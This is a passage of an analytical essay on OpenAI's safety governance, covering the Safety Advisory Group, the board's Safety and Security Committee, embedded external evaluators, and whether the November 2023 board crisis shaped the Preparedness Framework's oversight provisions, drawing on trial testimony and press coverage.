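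### The second scenario, a forecast of critical cyber risk

The other case is more urgent. A new prompting technique leads the Preparedness team to forecast critical cybersecurity risk within six months, so the team asks for the fast track. Waiting for the next monthly report could have taken up to a month, about a sixth of the time available.

The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive accept the evidence. OpenAI then stops training until the required safeguards are in place, and strengthens its security against anyone with a new motive to steal the model. The group proposes the safeguards, the chief executive approves them, and the board does not object. The team continues its monthly tests, and an outside audit must confirm the result before any development that would raise the model's risk level to critical.

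Delay is dangerous here because training continues until somebody stops it. Neither the people who found the problem nor the SAG could order a halt. They could ask for a quick decision and alert the chief executive. If he disagreed, they would depend on part-time directors who had perhaps a few days to learn about technical matters such as prompting techniques.

The two cases also differ on when the baselines take effect. In the persuasion case, the Chair's acceptance of the evidence "would trigger" them. In the cybersecurity case, OpenAI mentions the trigger only after saying that the chief executive has agreed. This may just be loose drafting, but it affects whether the chief executive was applying baselines already in force or deciding whether they took effect.

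Everyone agrees in both cases. OpenAI might have learned more from a third case, in which the SAG recommends a pause two days before a launch and the chief executive wants to go ahead. That case would have shown whether the launch waits for the board.

Something similar to the second scenario happened in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra and paused some work on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the pause as the company's decision but does not report what the SAG advised or who gave the order. Still, the pause shows that someone with authority was prepared to act before the rating was certain.

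### Advisers who work for the person they advise

At Mądry's talk on 9 December 2023, an audience member objected that the advisory group would consist only of people from OpenAI. He saw a "pretty clear selection bias" in who works there and asked about bringing in auditors from academia or existing AI safety researchers.

Mądry called it a good point and answered that the group's role was to guide OpenAI's internal governance, and that he had never said all its information would come from inside the company. OpenAI was also trying to build up a community of red teamers and third-party auditors, although the field was still young. He said he really didn't like groupthink and accepted that a few people with similar experiences would fall into it, however brilliant they were.

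His answer covers what the group would know but not how it would judge that information. Insiders would still decide how much any evidence from outsiders mattered. When another questioner asked about a way for people outside the company to report risks, Mądry said his team would gather their ideas but did not describe a channel for doing so.

The questioner was worried about the kind of person who joins OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group's members also owed their seats, and usually their jobs, to the executive they advised. One-year terms made this problem worse, because a chief executive who disliked a member's advice could wait a few months and appoint someone else without having to dismiss anyone. The US Federal Reserve gives its governors fourteen-year terms partly to protect them from this kind of pressure.

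The SAG would be weakest when the chief executive did not trust it, but a safeguard against bad decisions at the top should still work in that situation. Its members would not necessarily be timid, since engineers at AI companies often argue with their bosses, and a group that the chief executive trusts may have more influence than one imposed on him.

The best answer to this objection is that the Preparedness team's reports also go directly to the board. Directors would get the team's report as well as the Chair's recommendation, so they could notice if the recommendation played down a worrying result. Stein-Perlman welcomed this arrangement in his review and noted that few leading developers had promised to give their boards specific information. The main flaw is that the Chair or leadership could make the reports less frequent, although the board could presumably reverse that.

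The group's range of members was another strength. Mądry said it would include staff from product and research as well as from the three safety teams. People who build a product often know best how customers will use it and which safeguards will drive them away, but they also have the most to lose from a delay. Including them in an advisory group makes sense as long as the safety specialists can record their disagreement, which the beta framework did not guarantee.

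### What is known of the group at work

OpenAI does not appear to have named the SAG's first members or its first Chair. The first person publicly named as part of the group was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years and was chairing the SAG by April 2025, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had recently restructured its safety organization and consolidated "all governance" under the SAG.

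The SAG recommended the risk levels for GPT-4o in 2024 and determined in 2025 that o3 and o4-mini were below the high threshold. OpenAI released all three models. There is no public example of the SAG recommending that OpenAI withhold a finished model, or of leadership rejecting its advice, so its independence is hard to judge. The group may be weak, or it may not have reviewed a model that warranted withholding. The low scores of the early models make the second explanation plausible for 2024.

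OpenAI's April 2025 revision expanded the SAG's role. The group now approved threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and could order deeper testing of models that seemed close to critical. For each deployment covered by the framework, it could recommend going ahead, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones. It could also seek opinions from independent experts, which partly answered the objection from Mądry's audience.

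Leadership still made the final decision, and its duties now explicitly included "accepting any residual risks". It could also still appoint the members and the Chair, but the new text no longer mentioned consulting the board. OpenAI kept the filibuster clause and the fast track, though it now wrote only that "we" could request the fast track and did not assign that right to the Preparedness team.

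Employees gained the right to request a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive material. They could also report suspected violations of the framework under the company's policy on raising concerns.

When OpenAI announced the revision, it described the SAG as a team of "internal safety leaders". If that description is exact, the group had become narrower than the cross-section of the company Mądry promised. It may also have become less influenced by the wish to launch products, since fewer of its members would be responsible for selling them.

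### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, fewer than two weeks after the company disbanded the Superalignment team (Security Boulevard, *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism*, 2024). Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The committee would make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's processes and safeguards.

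OpenAI also put five of its own experts on the committee (OpenAI, 2024): Mądry, Lilian Weng (head of Safety Systems), John Schulman (alignment science), Matt Knight (security) and Jakub Pachocki (chief scientist). Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June 2024 when he became an OpenAI director.

This design was a poor check on the chief executive. Under the beta, Altman made the decisions and the board reviewed them. Now he would also help lead the committee that advised the board on safety, alongside Mądry, whose team had produced much of the evidence. The committee was well informed, but at least half of its original members would have been examining their own work or their staff's.

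OpenAI corrected most of this in September 2024. Altman left the committee, which became an independent oversight body of the board led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder reported that the committee could delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. The beta framework had already let the full board reverse a decision, but a power to delay is more useful before a launch because directors can use it while they are still unsure.

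OpenAI wrote at the time that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment for o1, and that both would keep receiving regular reports on later models and on monitoring after release. The 2025 revision gave the committee the right to see the process, review decisions and demand information, while the board kept the power to reverse decisions.

After the restructuring of October 2025, the committee was part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board and also had authority over the for-profit company. According to the foundation, Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He was able to question the tests themselves, because he had founded ARC, which tested GPT-4 before its release, and had since worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government.

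### The roles in November 2026

When OpenAI described its new stages of safety review on 18 November 2026, it wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the committee. That is weaker than the 2025 text, under which the SAG assessed every covered deployment. The new process also covers research and internal use, so it would be reasonable for senior people not to review routine cases. But the wording leaves open the important question of who decides which cases are routine.

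California sued OpenAI over its internal testing, alleging that the July attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because the company had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment "without proper oversight" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has yet tested that allegation, but the SAG's main duties under the 2025 framework concerned deployments. The beta was better on this point, at least on paper, because OpenAI wrote that its governance processes also applied to training runs.

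Outside auditing has advanced further. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* said that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company. Depending on the evaluation, these organizations can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and can talk to the researchers responsible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

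Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organizations but argued that their access fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. He hoped the pilot would lead to that. Even full access would leave the assessors roughly where the beta had put the Preparedness team, able to find and report a danger but not to stop the model. But unlike that team, they can publish their findings and don't owe their jobs to OpenAI's chief executive.

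## How the November 2023 board crisis bore on the governance provisions

OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, and he returned five days later. When OpenAI published the beta framework the next month, the new board, which the framework allowed to reverse his decisions, was less than four weeks old. The crisis may have influenced that provision, but the timing doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had been planning the framework since at least October.

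### Five days in November

The board that dismissed Altman had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired it. The other four made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, and they made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

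Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Mądry, followed. IBJ's report that Mądry quit fits other accounts of that night, and he was also reported to be joining Altman at Microsoft. So Mądry, who was leading work on the framework, had resigned in support of Altman, the chief executive whose decisions the framework would let directors reverse.

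On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. The next day 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too and apologized for his part in Altman's dismissal.

By the end of 21 November the two sides had agreed that Altman would return and that a new board would consist of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

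### Disputes over safety review

Much of the evidence about the old directors' complaints comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started a competitor, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Witnesses testified in depositions and at a trial in California in spring 2026. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled anyone.

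Several of the disputes involved the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), OpenAI's joint review body with Microsoft. OpenAI had told the UK summit that the DSB strongly emphasized adversarial testing and explicitly considered alignment. But in her deposition, which Lopatto (2026) covered for The Verge, Toner described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She also compared making AI models to alchemy, with no clear-cut way to test them for safety.

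The best-documented dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced less than two weeks before the dismissal. In a video deposition played in court on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department saw no need for the DSB to review a new model. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No." She had checked with Jason Kwon, then head of the legal department. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* adds that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

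People could reasonably disagree about whether the model needed a review, because OpenAI's public description of the DSB did not explain whether a new version of an approved model needed another one. But Murati's complaint was that Altman had attributed to the lawyers an opinion they had not given.

Sutskever's evidence adds less than it first appears to. At the request of the independent directors (D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley), he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", with a section on the DSB. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his testimony of 1 October 2025 that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported a review, but said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand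 knowledge".

McCauley also testified that Altman had been dishonest about the review of GPT-4 Turbo. She was an outside director, so she probably learned of it from Murati or the memo. Three people described the episode under oath, but their accounts may all depend on Murati's.

The most serious version of the claim, that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, was a contention by Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume it was true. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. His answer concerns a board's duties and isn't evidence of what happened.

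Two earlier disputes, both about GPT-4, are known mainly from press reports. Keach Hagey described them in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025, in an article drawn from her book about Altman. By her account, Altman told the board in late 2022 that the DSB had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, but Toner asked for proof and found that the DSB had approved only one.

Around the same time, Hagey wrote, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, and the independent directors heard about it from an employee. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment in India among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Some trial coverage also places the GPT-4 Turbo dispute in India, but the two events seem to have been months apart.

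The directors also had complaints unrelated to the DSB. McCauley testified that Altman had lied to another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Toner had recently published a paper that implicitly criticized OpenAI. McCauley grouped the board's concerns under resistance to oversight, lies, and worries raised by senior staff, and said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

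Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with it. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) notes that Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, which is a reason for some caution about her testimony.

### The replies from Altman and OpenAI

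When Molo asked Altman at the trial whether he had misled people in business, Altman first called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo repeated the question, and Altman answered, "I do not think so," according to DW. OpenAI's lawyer had pressed Sutskever on how little of his memo he had checked. Sutskever conceded that Altman's removal had been "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

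Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and said he undermined her and set executives against one another. She did not treat the GPT-4 Turbo dispute as mainly about safety. She still wanted him to remain chief executive, and she pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully because she feared the company would fall apart.

WilmerHale, the law firm that conducted the investigation Altman had agreed to, reached a similar conclusion about the cause. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI did not release a written report, so outsiders can't see how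 the firm weighed the DSB disputes.

In an interview that May, Toner said that Altman had given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at OpenAI.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a director could think GPT-4 was safe and still lose trust in a chief executive who misreported how the company had checked it. If that is roughly what happened, the old board lacked accurate information more than it lacked formal power, and any lesson OpenAI took from the crisis should be easiest to find in the rules on reporting.

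### What OpenAI wrote about governance before and after the crisis

OpenAI or Mądry described the framework's governance in four texts between October and December. The board crisis occurred between the October post and the Senate statement.

| | Post, 26 October | Senate statement, 6 December | Talk, 9 December | Beta, 18 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets regular reports | Not mentioned | Not specified | The advisory group and leadership | The advisory group, leadership and the board |
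| Who makes the final decision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | The chief executive or a person he designates |
| What the board of directors can do | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Review a decision, reverse it or order a different course |

*Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI's October post, promised "a governance structure for accountability and oversight" but gave no details. An advisory body first appears in the Senate statement, and its name first appears in the talk three days later. The board's power to reverse decisions first appears in the material OpenAI published on 18 December.

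In the Senate statement, Mądry wrote that the advisory body would bring together expertise from across the company "to inform safety decisions". OpenAI kept most of that sentence in the beta but changed the ending, so that the group would help "leadership and Board of Directors" prepare for the decisions they had to make. Mądry said at the talk that the monthly report went to the advisory body and leadership. Nine days later, the list of recipients also included the board.

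This is the best textual evidence that the board's role grew. But the Senate statement was short and the talk was informal, so Mądry could have left the board out of both even if it was already in the draft.

The dates also make it harder to attribute the governance provisions entirely to the crisis. Altman had been back for two weeks by 6 December, yet Mądry mentioned the board in neither of his December accounts. If the crisis led OpenAI to add the board to the framework, either Mądry left out a major change twice or OpenAI made it in the last few days before publication.

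### Three explanations

The boldest explanation is that the crisis produced the governance provisions. If so, there should be little evidence of them before 17 November, and they should address the previous board's complaints.

The beta framework's governance provisions address some of the problems raised in the board crisis. OpenAI wrote that the board would receive documents "without needing to proactively ask", which would have been welcome to a director who had to ask for proof that the Deployment Safety Board had approved something. But the GPT-4 Turbo dispute was about an executive deciding that a model could skip review, and the beta let the chief executive make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI could have made the group's review compulsory, or at least required a written record of who had waived it.

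The October texts are a bigger problem for this explanation, because OpenAI had already promised a governance structure and told the UK summit that it would use lessons from the DSB's review of GPT-4 to design the framework. So the DSB influenced the framework, or was meant to, before the dispute about the DSB became part of a public crisis. The lessons could have included the problems with the India test, in which case the crisis and the framework shared a cause without one producing the other.

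A more modest explanation is that the crisis changed the emphasis or timing of provisions that OpenAI was already writing. If so, the board should become more prominent in later texts, and it did. Taylor and Summers, newly responsible for a company whose last board had complained of being misled, might well have asked for regular reports. OpenAI's lawyers might also have wanted the chain of command in writing after a week in which three people had been chief executive. Both ideas are guesses, because there is no public record of what the new directors asked for.

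The case that the crisis changed the beta's timing is weaker. OpenAI had not announced a publication date in October, so outsiders cannot tell whether the crisis delayed the beta or sped it up. Mądry's resignation would have kept him from work for a few working days at most. OpenAI had a reason to publish quickly after the crisis, since a safety document would help reassure people, but it had also promised the framework to the UK summit.

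The remaining explanation is that OpenAI drafted the provisions independently of the crisis and restated a power the board already had. If so, an outline should exist from before 17 November, and the board should have had no more authority after the beta than before it. Both are true. The nonprofit board had controlled the company since 2019, and OpenAI's bylaws, which date from January 2016, let a majority of directors remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or warning. A board that can dismiss the chief executive can normally also tell him not to release a product.

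OpenAI also had a precedent for giving the board a role. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy of September 2023 required its board to approve changes to the policy. Any company writing a similar document that autumn might well have given its directors a role.

The board's existing right to overrule the chief executive explains the reversal power well. It explains the monthly report to directors from the testing team less well, because that right doesn't require such a report. Still, a careful drafter could have thought of the report without a crisis.

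The reversal clause is weak evidence for any of these explanations because OpenAI might easily have written it in all three cases. Suppose the chance of its appearing was 90 percent if the crisis shaped the text and 70 percent if it didn't. Someone who began with even odds should then update by:

0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.3

That raises the probability that the crisis mattered from 50 percent to about 56 percent. These figures are invented, but no plausible ones would make the clause decisive evidence. A draft of the governance section from early November would be much better evidence, but none appears to be public. Mądry described the drafting to Bloomberg but didn't specify when his team wrote this section.

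On the available evidence, the board's power to reverse decisions almost certainly predated the crisis. The crisis may have made OpenAI more careful to put that power in writing and to send the directors reports, but this is only a reasonable inference.

### The "veto" in the press

Many reporters wrongly presented the board's power as new. TechCrunch reported in its headline that OpenAI was giving its board "veto power on risky AI", and SiliconANGLE wrote in *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023) that the plan "will give" directors a veto over Altman. SiliconANGLE's headline was also wrong about the safety team, which could not block anything.

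Business Insider went further and wrote that final authority would lie with the board "rather than CEO Sam Altman". It then quoted OpenAI's own sentence, in which leadership is "the decision-maker" and the board "holds the right to reverse decisions". The word "holds" is consistent with the board already having that right, but one verb in a company announcement is weak evidence.

Bloomberg was more careful in its headline, which said that the board "can overrule" the chief executive without implying that the power was new. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) came closest to describing how the process would normally work, with the chief executive making day-to-day decisions and the board kept informed.

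"Veto" is a misleading word for the board's power under the beta framework. A veto usually stops a decision from taking effect, whereas OpenAI's board could reverse one that had already been carried out. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) avoided the problem by using OpenAI's own verb, "reverse."

Some articles linked the framework directly to the crisis. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described OpenAI as "retrenching after its November leadership shakeup". Inquirer's *OpenAI unveils AI risk assessment guidelines* covered the announcement alongside reports that directors had criticized Altman for putting speed ahead of questions about risk. The connection was newsworthy, but these articles are not evidence of why OpenAI wrote the provisions.

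### What a reversal power was worth after the board had lost

WilmerHale accepted that the old board had the right to dismiss Altman. The board lost the dispute because about 97 percent of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and investors wanted him back. The beta included a sentence confirming that directors could overrule him, but it did not address any of these pressures.

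The crisis may have weakened the board's power to reverse decisions. If a chief executive ignores a reversal, the board's last resort is to dismiss him, and everyone at OpenAI now knew how the staff might respond. Employees also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal had put at risk a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. An order to cancel an important launch could also threaten the value of their shares, though less severely.

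The directors' willingness to fight also matters. Sutskever testified that executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but his answer at the time was "definitely 'No'". A board that shares Sutskever's view can still stop a product, but it will probably back down if the staff makes the company's survival depend on the outcome.

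Overruling one decision is a much smaller step than dismissing the chief executive. Altman would keep his job, employees would have less reason to revolt, and the company might lose only a few weeks of sales. A board whose main power is dismissal will tolerate a lot before using it. OpenAI described reversal as an ordinary part of the process, which gave directors a way to intervene without starting another crisis.

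The framework also let the board justify stopping a launch with reasons that others could check. In November the directors accused Altman of a lack of candour but did not explain what he had done, and even Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against him, asked them for a fuller explanation. Under the framework, if the board stopped a launch because a model had scored high, it could point to a published rule and a set of test results. Employees who had worked on those tests might well take the board's side. This may be the most useful thing the beta did for the board, whether or not the drafters had November in mind.

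The board's ability to check Altman also depended on directors who were prepared to disagree with him and able to judge the evidence. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who worked on the risks of advanced AI, testified that the replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the directors who had left. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors, and so became a member of the body that could reverse his decisions.

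### What monthly reports added

A board that couldn't trust what the chief executive told it would probably gain more from the monthly reports than from the power to reverse decisions. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. Under the beta framework, directors would also hear from the people who tested the models.

The governance provisions would have helped most with a dispute like the one over the additions to GPT-4. Toner reportedly had to ask for proof of the Deployment Safety Board's approval, but under the beta framework the board would automatically have received the evidence behind a decision on a model's risk. In a case like GPT-4 Turbo, a report with no test results for a model about to go on sale would have been a warning, provided the directors knew about the launch.

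Even with the monthly report, the board might not have known about the ChatGPT launch in advance, because OpenAI did not require the report to include upcoming releases. ChatGPT used a fairly weak model by the framework's standards, so a report on catastrophic risk might have omitted it or listed it with low scores.

A repeat of the India test could also have gone unnoticed, because the model was OpenAI's but Microsoft ran the test. The DSB covered releases by both companies, although Microsoft had apparently bypassed it. The beta did not mention the DSB or explain how OpenAI would tell the board about a release by Microsoft.

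Another limitation was that directors who suspected Altman of misinforming them would have been checking his account against reports written by his own staff. Mądry, who headed the team, had resigned when the board dismissed Altman. That doesn't mean Mądry would have hidden a bad result, and anyone who did would also have had to mislead the Safety Advisory Group.
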